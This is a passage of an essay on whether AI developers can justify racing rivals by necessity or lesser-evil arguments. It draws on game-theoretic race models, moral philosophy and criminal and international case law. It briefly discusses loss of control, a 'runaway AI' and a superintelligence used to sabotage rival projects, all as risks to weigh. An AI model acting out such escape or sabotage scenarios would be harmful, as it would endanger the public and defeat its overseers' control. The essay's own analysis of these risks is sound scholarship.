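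A third approach puts the burden of proof on whoever imposes the risk. In criminal law, defendants who plead necessity must at least produce some evidence for it, and a developer that cannot say whether racing raises or lowers the danger has not done so. But if the rival's risk really would stay at 20%, a developer that abstains for lack of proof raises everyone's risk by five percentage points. This approach still seems the best of the three for judging a defence, because if a favourable guess were enough, both sides could race based on their own guesses, and the risk would go up for everyone.

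### What the race models assume

Formal models of AI races cannot supply the missing number, but they show how much depends on how each side reacts to the other. An early and influential model is "Racing to the Precipice", which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated in 2013. Teams of differing ability each choose a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, the fastest team wins, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. The risk can rise when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them and, surprisingly, when they have better information about each other.

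When two teams know each other's abilities, the leader can take precautions only up to its lead divided by the degree of enmity. If it takes more, the other team will find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. Enmity is complete when a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than disaster. With complete enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader's precautions are 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is half as strong, the chance is 40%.

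Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets no limit on how bad disaster can be, and gets a gloomier result. Two equally careful players are deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI first. Let π be the chance that the AI is safe, *V* its value to the winner, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* the cost of ruin to each player. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

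- for the leader, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the follower, −(1 − π)*D*

Leading beats following whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π. The cost of ruin doesn't affect this comparison, because both players suffer it whoever deploys. But deploying has a positive expected value only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where each player deploys to beat the other even though it expects a net loss. Suppose that deployment costs $1 trillion, ruin costs each player $100 trillion and the AI is 90% likely to be safe. A player will then deploy an AI worth as little as $1.1 trillion, although it expects a net loss on anything worth less than $12.2 trillion. Making ruin ten times as costly raises the second figure to about $112 trillion but does not change the first.

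The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that when one player holds back, the other still deploys at the same moment and with the same chance of ruin. In the worked example, this means the rival's risk stays at 20% whatever the developer does. If holding back led the rival to wait and test for longer, the follower would face a lower chance of ruin than the leader, and *D* would stay in the comparison.

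Even if the assumption holds, the model explains racing without justifying it. When both players are equally careful, overtaking the other doesn't prevent a catastrophe and only changes who gets the prize. With the figures above, a planner in Tan's model who counted both players' losses from ruin would wait until the AI was worth $23.3 trillion. The model leaves out everyone else's losses, which a lesser-evil argument has to include.

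A player does have a moral reason to race when it believes that it is safer than the other. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", which equals *D* multiplied by the difference in safety. If a player thinks its own AI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 80%, the premium is $10 trillion, so it would deploy first even if the AI had no other value to it. The more a player fears catastrophe, the larger the premium and the stronger the reason to hurry. Both players can believe that they are the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

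Advocates of racing tend to assume that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and want to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are true, a race would be extremely dangerous. A rival with nuclear weapons would have reason to attack before the project was finished. Only a very sudden jump in capability would give such an advantage, and a sudden jump would leave little time to work out how to control the AI. Whoever did control it would have power over their own country as well as foreign ones.

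Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma, each prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. The difference matters for necessity because a state that races in a trust dilemma may be creating the danger it cites to justify racing.

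Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same conclusion in steps. They start with the payoffs they think advocates of racing assume: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the risks, then racing alone to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. Finally, they raise mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so the tables are only as convincing as the arguments for each change.

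At every step, a state facing a determined racer still does better by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether to race against an opponent that is certain to race. They think this case is unrealistic, and that one side's racing makes the other's more likely. In the worked example, the second point is a reason to expect the rival's risk to fall if the developer abstains, though not necessarily below 15%.

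*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers a state whose rival races regardless. In its model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe, while one that pauses and still wins has none. Suppose two evenly matched states compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win. The paper's formulas imply that a state should pause alongside a pausing rival if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Against a racing rival, it should pause alone if catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the second threshold to about 2.2.

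Someone who thinks extinction is a hundred times as bad as winning is good would therefore pause even if the rival did not. But this is partly because pausing in the model is less drastic than giving up. With the first set of figures, a state that pauses alone still wins 18% of the time, whereas a developer that shuts down cannot win. Roussel and colleagues also find conditions in which the front-runner pauses and the state behind it races to overtake, the outcome American opponents of a pause fear.

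### The best case for racing

The worked example counts only catastrophes, so it leaves out one reason to race. A rival could also build AI safely and use it to dominate everyone else. Much of what Amodei and Bessent say about China reflects this worry, and including it can change whether racing is the lesser evil.

Suppose that the rival would slow down if the developer abstained, so that its risk fell to 12%. Abstaining then means a 12% chance of catastrophe and an 88% chance that the rival wins safely and dominates. Racing means a 15% chance of catastrophe and a 40% chance of domination by the rival. Racing therefore raises the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points and lowers the chance of domination by 48. It is the lesser evil if domination is more than one-sixteenth as bad as catastrophe. If catastrophe means that everybody dies, domination would have to be worse than about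 half a billion deaths.

That is a lot, but a permanent world dictatorship might be that bad or worse. A safe Chinese victory would not necessarily lead to one, though. If it had a one in ten chance of doing so, the dictatorship would have to be more than 60% as bad as extinction for racing to be the lesser evil.

Advocates of racing can add that a lead can be used to improve safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses a version of this argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for extra work on alignment. Some also argue that going slowly improves safety less than one might expect, an argument that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present fairly although they reject racing. Researchers may need very capable models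 to learn how to align them, and may need the models' help with the research. If so, slowing down AI also slows down alignment research.

A leader has quite a good case for staying ahead if it will definitely spend its lead on safety and its rival will definitely race. But this is a case for keeping a lead and then slowing down, and Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the government being willing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also note that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses.

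The worked example leaves out war, which is one of the three risks in Rendall and colleagues' title, along with losing the race and losing control of AI. If racing added a five-point chance of a war as bad as the other catastrophes, that would cancel the advantage of racing even against a rival whose risk stayed at 20%. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. That weakens the argument from domination, which depends on how much worse a rival's victory would be than the developer's own.

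### Why a small gain may not be enough

Suppose racing does turn out safer, with a 15% risk instead of 20%. Any margin satisfies the Model Penal Code's balance of harms, but many moral philosophers require more when an act would infringe somebody's rights. Most people think it permissible to turn a runaway tram away from five people and onto one, but far fewer would kill ten to save eleven. Helen Frowe, who writes on the ethics of defensive harm, holds that a lesser-evil justification overrides a right the victim still has, so the harm averted must be substantially greater than the harm inflicted. Rights would not protect people much if any small reduction in total harm could outweigh them.

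By this standard, the developer's margin is thinner than it may look. Racing creates a 5% chance that the developer causes a catastrophe and removes a 10% chance that the rival does, so it averts twice as much expected harm as it inflicts. That ratio would reach the tram case's five to one only if the developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, should it win, were 4% or less. Philosophers do not agree on the exact ratio required, which might be higher for someone who expects to profit from the act.

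Frowe also argues, in "Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming" (2018), that a person who has such a justification is ordinarily required to act on it, unless doing so would demand too great a sacrifice from them. If racing were the lesser evil, a careful developer that stopped would then usually be doing wrong. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. A pure lesser-evil argument has no such stopping point, so a developer with a 40% risk of catastrophe would have to keep going as long as its rival's risk was high enough.

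Frances Kamm argues in *Intricate Ethics* (2007) that it also matters how the harm comes about. On her account, one may turn the tram, because moving it away from the five itself endangers the one, but one may not stop it with a bomb that also kills a bystander, because the means of rescue causes that death, not the rescue itself. A developer that builds a dangerous AI to forestall a rival's looks more like the bomber, since it adds a second danger.

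The developer can reasonably reply that in both tram cases some people die so that others may live, whereas an AI catastrophe would threaten the same people whoever caused it. If racing cuts everyone's risk from 20% to 15%, it does not sacrifice some people for others. It is more like operating on an unconscious patient who has a 20% chance of dying without the operation and a 15% chance with it. A surgeon would not need a five-to-one margin to justify operating. But developers and governments could ask the public whether it accepts the risk, which a surgeon cannot ask an unconscious patient.

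The reply also works only if racing lowers the risk of catastrophe. It fails if racing raises that risk from, for example, 12% to 15% to prevent domination by China. Someone in Ghana might not care very much which superpower leads in AI, and many people in China would presumably prefer their own country to win. Both would face a greater chance of dying so that other people could avoid a future they fear. In that case, the developer would need to show that the harm prevented outweighs the added risk by a large margin. The argument would also have to satisfy the fifth premise, on which the law can be stricter than moral philosophy. For example, an international tribunal refused to let duress excuse Dražen Erdemović's shooting of prisoners near Srebrenica.

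## Legal bars on killing under pressure, applied to extinction risk

Even if racing were the lesser evil, the law might still forbid it. In many countries, neither duress nor necessity is a defence to murder, no matter how much pressure the killer was under or how many lives the killing saved. This rule might apply to a developer that accepts a 10% chance of killing everybody, depending on why judges adopted it and how much of their reasoning still applies when nobody means to kill anyone.

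### One life for another

The yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic in July 1884, leaving three men and a boy in an open boat with two tins of turnips and no fresh water. On the twentieth day the captain, Tom Dudley, with the agreement of the mate, Edwin Stephens, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was 17 and very ill. The three men lived on Parker's body until a ship rescued them four days later. The jury found that the men would probably have died otherwise, and that Parker would probably have died before them.

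In *R v Dudley and Stephens* the judges nevertheless held the two men guilty of murder. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" The people who stood to gain from the killing had decided it was necessary. They had picked the weakest person in the boat, although killing him was no more necessary than killing one of themselves. The Crown commuted their death sentences to six months in prison.

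A century later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, similarly refused the defence of duress to killers and accomplices alike in *R v Howe & Bannister* (1987). Howe, aged 19, and Bannister, aged 20, took orders from an older man called Murray. They beat a 17-year-old after Murray threatened them with the same treatment, and another member of the group then strangled the victim. The next night, on Murray's orders, Howe and Bannister strangled a second young man. Lord Mackay found it repugnant that anyone should have the right to choose that one innocent person should die rather than another.

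That is a good reason to deny that such killings are justified, but it does not show that they are inexcusable. *Killing Under Duress* (1989), a philosophical article on the case, criticizes the Lords for relying on too simple a view of duress, since some acts under duress are justified and others only excusable. Some of the judges also had doubts. In a 1997 opinion for the ICTY, the United Nations criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, Ninian Stephen notes that Lord Brandon voted for the rule while calling it neither logical nor just.

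*R v Gotts* (1992) extended the rule to attempted murder. A father told his 16-year-old son to kill the boy's mother and threatened to shoot him if he refused. The boy stabbed her, but she survived. The Lords ruled by three to two that he could not plead duress, partly because attempted murder requires an intention to kill, whereas a murderer may have intended only serious injury. The trial judge had put the boy on probation. Lord Lowry, dissenting, thought such leniency defeated the rule's purpose, because it is odd to let duress reduce the punishment for a crime considered too odious for duress to excuse.

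### Shooting down a hijacked airliner

A German law of 2005 let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The judges held that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects, because it would kill them to save others and leave them no way to escape.

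The judges held that a life has the same protection however little of it remains, rejecting the argument by the law's defenders that the passengers were doomed anyway. They added that usually nobody on the ground could be sure the passengers were doomed, since a fighter pilot can see little of what happens in the cabin. They called the idea that people consent to being shot down when they board an aeroplane "an entirely preposterous fiction." They saw no such objection to shooting down an aircraft that carried only the hijackers, who could save themselves by giving up.

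The judges left open whether citizens might have a duty to sacrifice their lives to stop an attack aimed at destroying society. A government that feared permanent domination by a foreign AI might try to invoke such a duty, but it would have to treat a rival's research programme as an attack.

They also left open whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime. Germany's criminal code excuses people who do wrong to avert an otherwise unavoidable danger to their own life or that of someone close to them, even if they kill someone. A German court can therefore excuse a killing that parliament could not have authorised. Similarly, a frightened engineer at an AI company might be excused even if a government had no justification for licensing the race.

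### Systems without an absolute bar

The Model Penal Code allows duress as a defence to murder, but many of the American states that borrowed from it did not. By Judge Stephen's count in 1997, 32 states had adopted its section on duress, and only 12 of them allowed the defence for murder on the same terms as for other crimes. The Code's choice-of-evils defence can also cover killing. The official commentary gives the example of a person who breaches a dyke because it is the only way to save a town, knowing that the water will flood a farm and kill the people there.

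The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court, also has no exception for killing. Article 31(1)(d) requires that:

1. duress caused the act, and resulted from a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the defendant or another person;
2. the defendant acted "necessarily and reasonably" to avoid the threat;
3. the defendant did not intend to cause a greater harm than the one they sought to avoid.

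The threat may come from other people or from circumstances beyond the defendant's control. A developer that sincerely believed racing would save lives could meet the third condition even if it was mistaken, but sincerity would not be enough to meet the second.

The case of the conjoined twins in *Re A* (2000), whom the court called Jodie and Mary, shows how narrow an exception can be. Mary depended on Jodie's heart and lungs, and the strain would have killed both girls within months. An operation would probably save Jodie but would kill Mary within minutes. Their parents refused consent. Lord Justice Ward compared the operation to defending Jodie against Mary, who was killing her sister through no fault of her own. Lord Justice Brooke accepted necessity and distinguished *Dudley and Stephens* because the doctors did not have to choose a victim, since Mary's condition already meant she would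 die early.

Surgeons separated the girls that November, and Mary died while Jodie lived. Ward had confined his ruling to cases in which one person cannot survive and, by staying alive, will soon kill another. The people whom an AI catastrophe would kill are not dying, and most of them endanger nobody.

### The soldier at Branjevo farm

Dražen Erdemović, a Croat aged 23, belonged to a sabotage unit of the Bosnian Serb army. On 16 July 1995, a few days after Srebrenica fell, his unit went to Branjevo farm, where buses were bringing Muslim men and boys for execution. Erdemović said he refused to shoot, and the others told him to hand over his rifle and line up with the victims. He had a wife and a baby son. He took part, and thought he had killed about 70 of the roughly 1,200 people who died there. When the squad was then ordered to kill another 500 people in a nearby hall, he and some others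 refused, and different soldiers carried out the killings.

Erdemović pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity and received ten years in prison. On appeal in 1997, the judges ruled by three to two that duress could not be a complete defence for a soldier who had killed innocent people.

Judges Gabrielle McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah gave the majority's main reasons in a joint opinion, also published by the ICTY (1997). They found no settled international rule. Most countries with civil-law codes allowed duress as a defence to every crime, while nearly all common-law countries refused it for murder. The two groups agreed only that duress makes a person less blameworthy. McDonald and Vohrah therefore relied on policy. They argued that if national courts would not excuse a single killing, an international court could hardly excuse a massacre, especially since commanders often threaten reluctant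 soldiers. They denied that this required soldiers to be heroes, because a court could reduce the sentence, to nothing if necessary.

Cassese (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, drew the opposite conclusion from the lack of a special rule for killing. He argued that the ordinary rule on duress should apply. Its conditions are much like those in English law, and one is that the crime must be proportionate to the threat. Cassese doubted that anyone who killed to save his own life could ever meet this condition. But he thought it could be met if other soldiers were going to kill the victims whatever the defendant did, since refusing would then save nobody and add the defendant's death.

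Cassese imagined a driver who learns on arrival that he has brought his passengers to their execution. The killers tell him to shoot one of them or die himself, so that his own guilt will keep him quiet. Cassese did not think society could reasonably expect the driver to give up his life for nothing. Nor did he think a light sentence would put matters right, since the driver would still be a convicted criminal. Stephen, the other dissenter, argued that English judges had developed their rule for cases where the choice was between one life and another, whereas Erdemović had faced a choice between "one life or both."

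McDonald and Vohrah replied that this exception would produce strange results, acquitting a soldier whose victims would have died anyway but convicting a father who shot strangers to save his child, although an ordinary person might give in just as readily in either case. This objection is good if duress depends only on how much pressure a person can stand. It is weaker if what refusing would achieve also matters, because Erdemović's refusal would have helped others less than the father's.

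The appeal judges sent the case back because Erdemović had not understood what he was pleading guilty to. In 1998 he pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime, and received a five-year prison sentence.

His plea contains the strongest form of the replaceability argument, and even the dissenters accepted it only because he was threatened with death. They did not suggest that a volunteer in the firing squad could defend himself by saying that the victims would have died anyway. A developer that cites its rivals is much closer to the volunteer, since it risks losing money and influence, rather than its life, if it refuses.

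The public is also not doomed in the way the prisoners were. Cassese warned that a court might find it "too speculative" to say that the victims would have died anyway. In the worked example, the chance that everybody survives is still at least 80% if the developer abstains.

### From killing to imposing a risk

Read literally, most of these bars do not apply to racing. To convict a developer of murder, an English court would have to find that the developer intended to kill or seriously injure someone. It may infer that intention if the developer foresaw death as virtually certain, but a 10% or 20% chance falls far short of that. If a reckless release killed people, the likelier charge would be manslaughter, for which duress remains available in principle. The driver in *Conway*, who fled from plain-clothes police, pleaded duress to a charge of endangering others. The boy in *Gotts* could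 not plead it, even though his mother survived, because he had meant to kill her. A company whose recklessness killed thousands might therefore have a defence that he lacked.

American law is stricter about risk. In *Commonwealth v. Malone*, decided in Pennsylvania in 1946, a 17-year-old put one cartridge into a five-chamber revolver, held it against a friend's side and pulled the trigger three times, killing him on the third. The boy said he had not meant to hurt his friend, but the court put the chance of a shot at 60% or more and upheld his murder conviction. The Model Penal Code likewise treats a reckless killing as murder if it shows extreme indifference to the value of human life. A developer that took a bad enough risk could therefore be barred from pleading duress in a state that refuses it for all murders.

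Some of the exclusions that McDonald and Vohrah list go beyond murder. Australia's Northern Territory excluded manslaughter and crimes of causing grievous bodily harm, and Canada's long list included robbery and arson.

A variation on Erdemović's case suggests that the moral difference between killing and imposing a risk is one of degree. Suppose the soldiers hand him a revolver with one bullet in ten chambers and tell him to aim it at a prisoner's head and pull the trigger once. Doing so is much less bad than firing a fully loaded gun, but it still needs a very good excuse. It would need a better one if the shot could kill everybody on earth.

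The German judges also treated risk as a matter of degree. They knew that shooting down an aircraft carrying only hijackers might drop wreckage on people below. They did not rule out every such shootdown for that reason, but said the minister had to take the danger into account each time. By that standard, a developer would have to answer for how large a risk it imposed and why, but would not face an absolute ban on imposing risk.

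### Which of the reasons still apply

Judges have defended the bars mainly by arguing that nobody may choose whose life counts, that victims are not means to other people's ends, and that the law must apply even to people under pressure.

Coleridge's objection to choosing between lives has less force if racing lowers everyone's risk, but the benefits and risks of speed are not evenly spread. A seriously ill woman of seventy might gain a great deal if powerful AI arrives two years sooner and leads to a cure for her illness. A healthy child would gain little from those two years and could lose a whole lifetime. A developer that hurries to bring cures sooner is putting the woman's interests ahead of the child's. Coleridge also worried that the people judging the necessity are the ones who profit, and this applies almost unchanged to a company racing for market share.

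Racing does not use people as a means, as Dudley and Stephens used Parker when they ate his body, because human extinction would be of no use to any developer. The German judges had a broader objection, which was to the state deciding alone whether helpless people would live. The passengers' deaths would not have helped anyone either, since the air force needed to destroy the aircraft. The public is in a somewhat similar position to the passengers, since nobody can move out of reach of a runaway AI. Yet people who live under a flight path also have little say over the aircraft above them, and few would say that airlines treat them as objects. The judges' objection therefore seems to apply only when the risk is large and the public has had no real part in the decision.

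Lord Simon, a British judge whom McDonald and Vohrah quote, feared that if duress excused killing, a gang leader could win immunity for his followers by terrorising them. That concern doesn't carry over to AI companies, which aren't trying to win immunity for their rivals. But McDonald and Vohrah also wanted soldiers to know in advance that they could not rely on duress. That kind of warning should work better on developers, because a board has months to decide and can consult its lawyers, while a man at gunpoint has only seconds.

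There is little evidence that the warning works. Stephen pointed out that civil-law countries admit duress as a defence to murder without the consequences that English judges feared. McDonald and Vohrah thought they could learn little from this about wars, in which threats are far more common. They could accept a strict rule because a judge can show mercy at sentencing. No judge would be left to show mercy after an extinction, and the possibility of mercy doesn't help a developer decide whether to go ahead.

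### Endangering the people one means to protect

In *Dudley and Stephens* and the German case, the people who would die were not the people who would be saved. A developer that says it is protecting the public endangers the same people it claims to protect, so hostage rescues are a closer comparison. In October 2002, Chechen militants seized a Moscow theatre with more than 900 people inside and threatened to blow it up. Russian forces pumped in a narcotic gas before they stormed the building, and about 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas.

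In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted Russia's decision to use gas in a hostage rescue, because the gas left the hostages a high chance of survival. But it held that Russia had violated their right to life by planning the rescue badly. Medical help was late and poorly organised, and many of the victims might have lived with better care.

If a developer argued that it too may endanger people in order to save them, the reasoning in *Finogenov* would require it to take every precaution that the rescue allowed, but racing developers often give up precautions to save time. The developer would also need to explain why the decision was its to make. The Russian government at least had public authority to act, and few people would have accepted a private company gassing the theatre on its own initiative.

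### The risks that society already permits

Developers can also point out that societies permit small risks of death. Cars kill more than a million people a year worldwide, yet no government has banned them. A rule against ever endangering an innocent person would also shut down airlines and most factories, so the bars on killing cannot extend to every risk.

The permitted risks are much smaller, though. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most that an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public, even in the wider interest of society. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% over a decade is about 1 in 100 a year, roughly a hundred times that limit. A developer responsible for a fiftieth of that risk would still exceed the limit.

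Most drivers also endanger each other about equally. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in "Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory" (1972) that people should have to pay for the harm they cause when they expose others to much more danger than they face in return. A few AI companies put billions of people at risk without facing any comparable risk from them.

A developer might answer that racing adds no risk because a rival's AI would be even more dangerous. A factory owner who made the same argument about a competitor's plant would still have to meet the limit.

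## Whether a rival's future AI is an imminent threat

Courts are more willing to accept duress or necessity as an excuse when the danger is imminent, meaning that the harm is close or that the last chance to prevent it is passing. A developer that cites competition as an excuse fears AI that its rival has not built yet, and it may be hard to call that danger imminent in either sense.

### Why the law cares about timing

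Suppose a man tells his neighbour that he will burn down her barn at the end of the month. His threat doesn't permit her to break into his house tonight and lock him in the cellar. She can't yet know that she needs to, because he may calm down or move away. She also has time to call the police, who have a better claim than she does to decide what to do about him. If she finds him in the barn with a lit match, neither reason for holding back applies, and she may knock him down.

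Imminence is therefore evidence that an act is necessary, and requiring it gives lawful authorities a chance to act first. Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought people could meet violence with force at once because legal action afterwards was no adequate remedy. But Allhoff argues that the law should drop the imminence requirement wherever force is necessary, because the requirement would condemn people to die when force is their only way to survive.

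Most American states still require both. In *Commonwealth v. Sands* (2001), a Virginia woman had shot her husband while he lay in bed watching television. He had beaten her for years and threatened to kill her. The state's Supreme Court held that she could not plead self-defence, because nothing he was doing when she shot him put her in immediate danger.

*Model Penal Code section 3.04*, the Code's rule on self-defence, is looser. It allows force that the defender believes is "immediately necessary" against unlawful force "on the present occasion." The response has to be needed now, even if the harm would come later. The drafters avoided the word "imminent" on purpose. Their commentary says a person may disable an assailant who is leaving to fetch reinforcements, although no attack will come until he returns.

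Paul Robinson made the same point in *Criminal Law Defenses* (1984). A kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill him in a week, and brings him food every morning. On the strict reading, the captive must wait until the kidnapper is standing over him with a knife, when it may be too late to escape. In another of Robinson's examples, a ship's crew finds a slow leak soon after leaving port, and the captain refuses to turn back. The ship will stay afloat for two days, but by then it will be too far from land, so the crew must mutiny now.

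Developers who appeal to rivals would like to be in the crew's position. Kimberly Kessler Ferzan's *Defending Imminence* (2004) suggests a difficulty with dropping the imminence requirement altogether. She argues that imminence shows that the other person has begun an attack, and that without the requirement people could use force against anyone they had reason to fear. The kidnapper has already attacked his captive by locking him up, but a Chinese company that trains a large model has not attacked anyone, even if its government might later misuse the result.

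A developer can fairly answer that it does not need to show that it is responding to an attack, because it is not using force against the Chinese company. Robinson's crew were not under attack either. But this answer weakens the developer's excuse, because defensive force falls on an attacker, who has less right to complain about it, whereas the risks of racing fall on people who have threatened nobody.

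### Anne Frank and the hijackers

The hijackers who fled from Iraq are a hard case for the strict reading. According to the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Mustafa Shakir Abdul-Hussain* (1998), they were Shia Muslims, most of them fugitives from Saddam Hussein's regime, and Abdul-Hussain was under sentence of death. By the summer of 1996 they had overstayed in Sudan, most of them on forged papers, and feared deportation. They boarded a flight from Khartoum to Amman with plastic knives and salt-filled mustard bottles disguised as grenades, and forced the crew to fly to London's Stansted airport.

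The trial judge refused to let the jury consider duress. He reasoned that the Sudanese would first have to detect the men, arrest them, decide to deport them and do so, and the Iraqis would then have to execute them. Two of the men had already avoided deportation from Jordan by bribery. The judge thought the law required "virtually a spontaneous reaction" to danger, and the hijacking had been planned over nearly three weeks.

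The Court of Appeal held that this was too strict, because the peril must be imminent but the killing need not be about to happen. If Anne Frank had stolen a car to escape from Amsterdam, the judges said, English law would not have required her to wait for "the Gestapo's knock on the door." They quashed the hijackers' convictions without deciding whether hijacking a passenger plane was a proportionate response.

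In *R v Hasan* (2005), the House of Lords moved back towards the strict reading. Lord Bingham said that if a defendant did not expect the threatened harm to follow immediately or almost immediately, there might be little doubt that he could have avoided the crime, for example by going to the police. In this reasoning, delay matters mainly because it usually leaves a way to avoid the crime. That is compatible with the Anne Frank example, since she could not have gone to the police. Barclay (2022), in *Necessity and coercion in Scots criminal law*, proposes that Scottish courts ask directly whether the response was reasonable, instead of whether the threat was immediate.

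An American developer is better placed than Anne Frank was, because its government is on its side and its executives can talk to officials whenever they like. The danger to her was also much better established, since the Gestapo were already deporting Jews from Amsterdam when she went into hiding. A developer's fears about China depend on a chain of events at least as long as the one the trial judge described.

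### When states plead necessity

States that break international obligations can also plead necessity. The main rule is Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. A state may rely on it only if:

1. breaking the obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril";
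2. doing so does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole;
3. the obligation does not itself exclude the plea;
4. the state has not contributed to the emergency.

Under the commentary that the United Nations published with the article, "only way" is a strict requirement. A state loses the plea if it had another lawful option, even one that was more expensive or required cooperation with other states. The wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967 is close to a model case. The tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began to spill oil towards the coast. Britain tried other remedies first, then bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested.

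The leading judgment concerns a much more distant danger. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build dams on the Danube at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. In 1989 Hungary stopped work, saying the project would ruin wetlands and threaten Budapest's drinking water. It pleaded a "state of ecological necessity." The International Court of Justice accepted in 1997 that the environment was an essential interest but rejected the plea.

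The judges held that "mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" was not enough, however serious the uncertainties. But they added that a distant peril can count as imminent once it is proven to be certain and inevitable. Hungary had no such proof. A committee of its own Academy of Sciences had said in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would require at least five years of monitoring after construction. Hungary also had other options, such as purifying river water for Budapest, though this would have cost more. Negotiations that might have changed the project were also under way.

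No treaty forbids a state to race to build AI. But the International Court of Justice has repeated that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states, and one can imagine a similar duty not to let a runaway AI shut down another country's hospitals. A state that breached such a duty by racing and then pleaded necessity would have to prove that the rival's AI was a certain peril, which nobody has done. It would also struggle to meet the second condition, that the breach not seriously impair an essential interest of the international community, because racing could threaten everyone else's survival.

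### The *Caroline* and preventive war

The best-known statement on imminence between states concerns the *Caroline*, a steamer that was carrying men and supplies to rebels in Canada. British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." Lawyers usually cite this passage on self-defence, although according to the United Nations commentary the case was really about necessity.

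Hardly any decision about AI strategy could satisfy Webster's formula, since governments and boards deliberate about such decisions for months. Many people also think the formula is too strict for modern weapons. The 2002 US national security strategy called for adapting the idea of an imminent threat to enemies who might strike without warning with weapons of mass destruction. The United States invaded Iraq the next year. That was a preventive war, fought against a danger that might develop later, rather than a pre-emptive strike against an attack about to begin. Inspectors later found no stockpiles of the weapons that had been the main reason for invading.

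Michael Walzer proposed a test between these extremes in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). A state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. China is certainly working hard on AI, and waiting might increase the risk. The evidence that China intends injury is weaker. It wants to lead in AI, but so does the United States, and Walzer did not think a state's growing power alone gave its neighbours a reason to attack.

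Racing to build AI is much less drastic than war, so a threat too remote to justify bombing Chinese data centres might still justify racing. Most people would accept that a government may spend heavily on defence against a danger ten years away. But racing might put the whole world at risk, which ordinary defence spending does not.

### What a developer would have to prove

Bessent's "nothing else matters" leaves out the steps between a Chinese lead and a disaster. To show that a rival's AI is an imminent threat, a developer or state would have to show that:

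1. the rival is close to building AI powerful enough to matter;
2. getting there first would give the rival a decisive advantage;
3. the rival would use the advantage to dominate others;
4. nobody could later undo the result.

If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance that all four happen is about 41%. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of all four is about 6%. Both figures are far below the International Court of Justice's standard of "certain and inevitable".

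The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 shows why the later steps need separate evidence. The United States had already used the bomb against Japan, yet it didn't use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, and the monopoly ended when the Soviets tested their own bomb. A monopoly on superintelligence might last longer, since the AI could help its owner sabotage rival projects, but anyone who relies on that possibility has to argue for it.

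Any standard for what counts as an imminent threat must apply equally to a rival's AI and the developer's own. An advocate of racing can fairly object that certainty is too much to ask when the harm is permanent world dictatorship. People buy fire insurance without proof that their houses will burn down, and a 6% chance of losing political freedom for good is worth a lot of effort to avoid. But anyone who counts a 6% chance of domination as an imminent peril must also count the chance that AI kills everyone, which Hubinger estimates is higher. If only certain perils count, neither qualifies, and the developer has no imminent threat to plead.

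### The forecasts of November 2026

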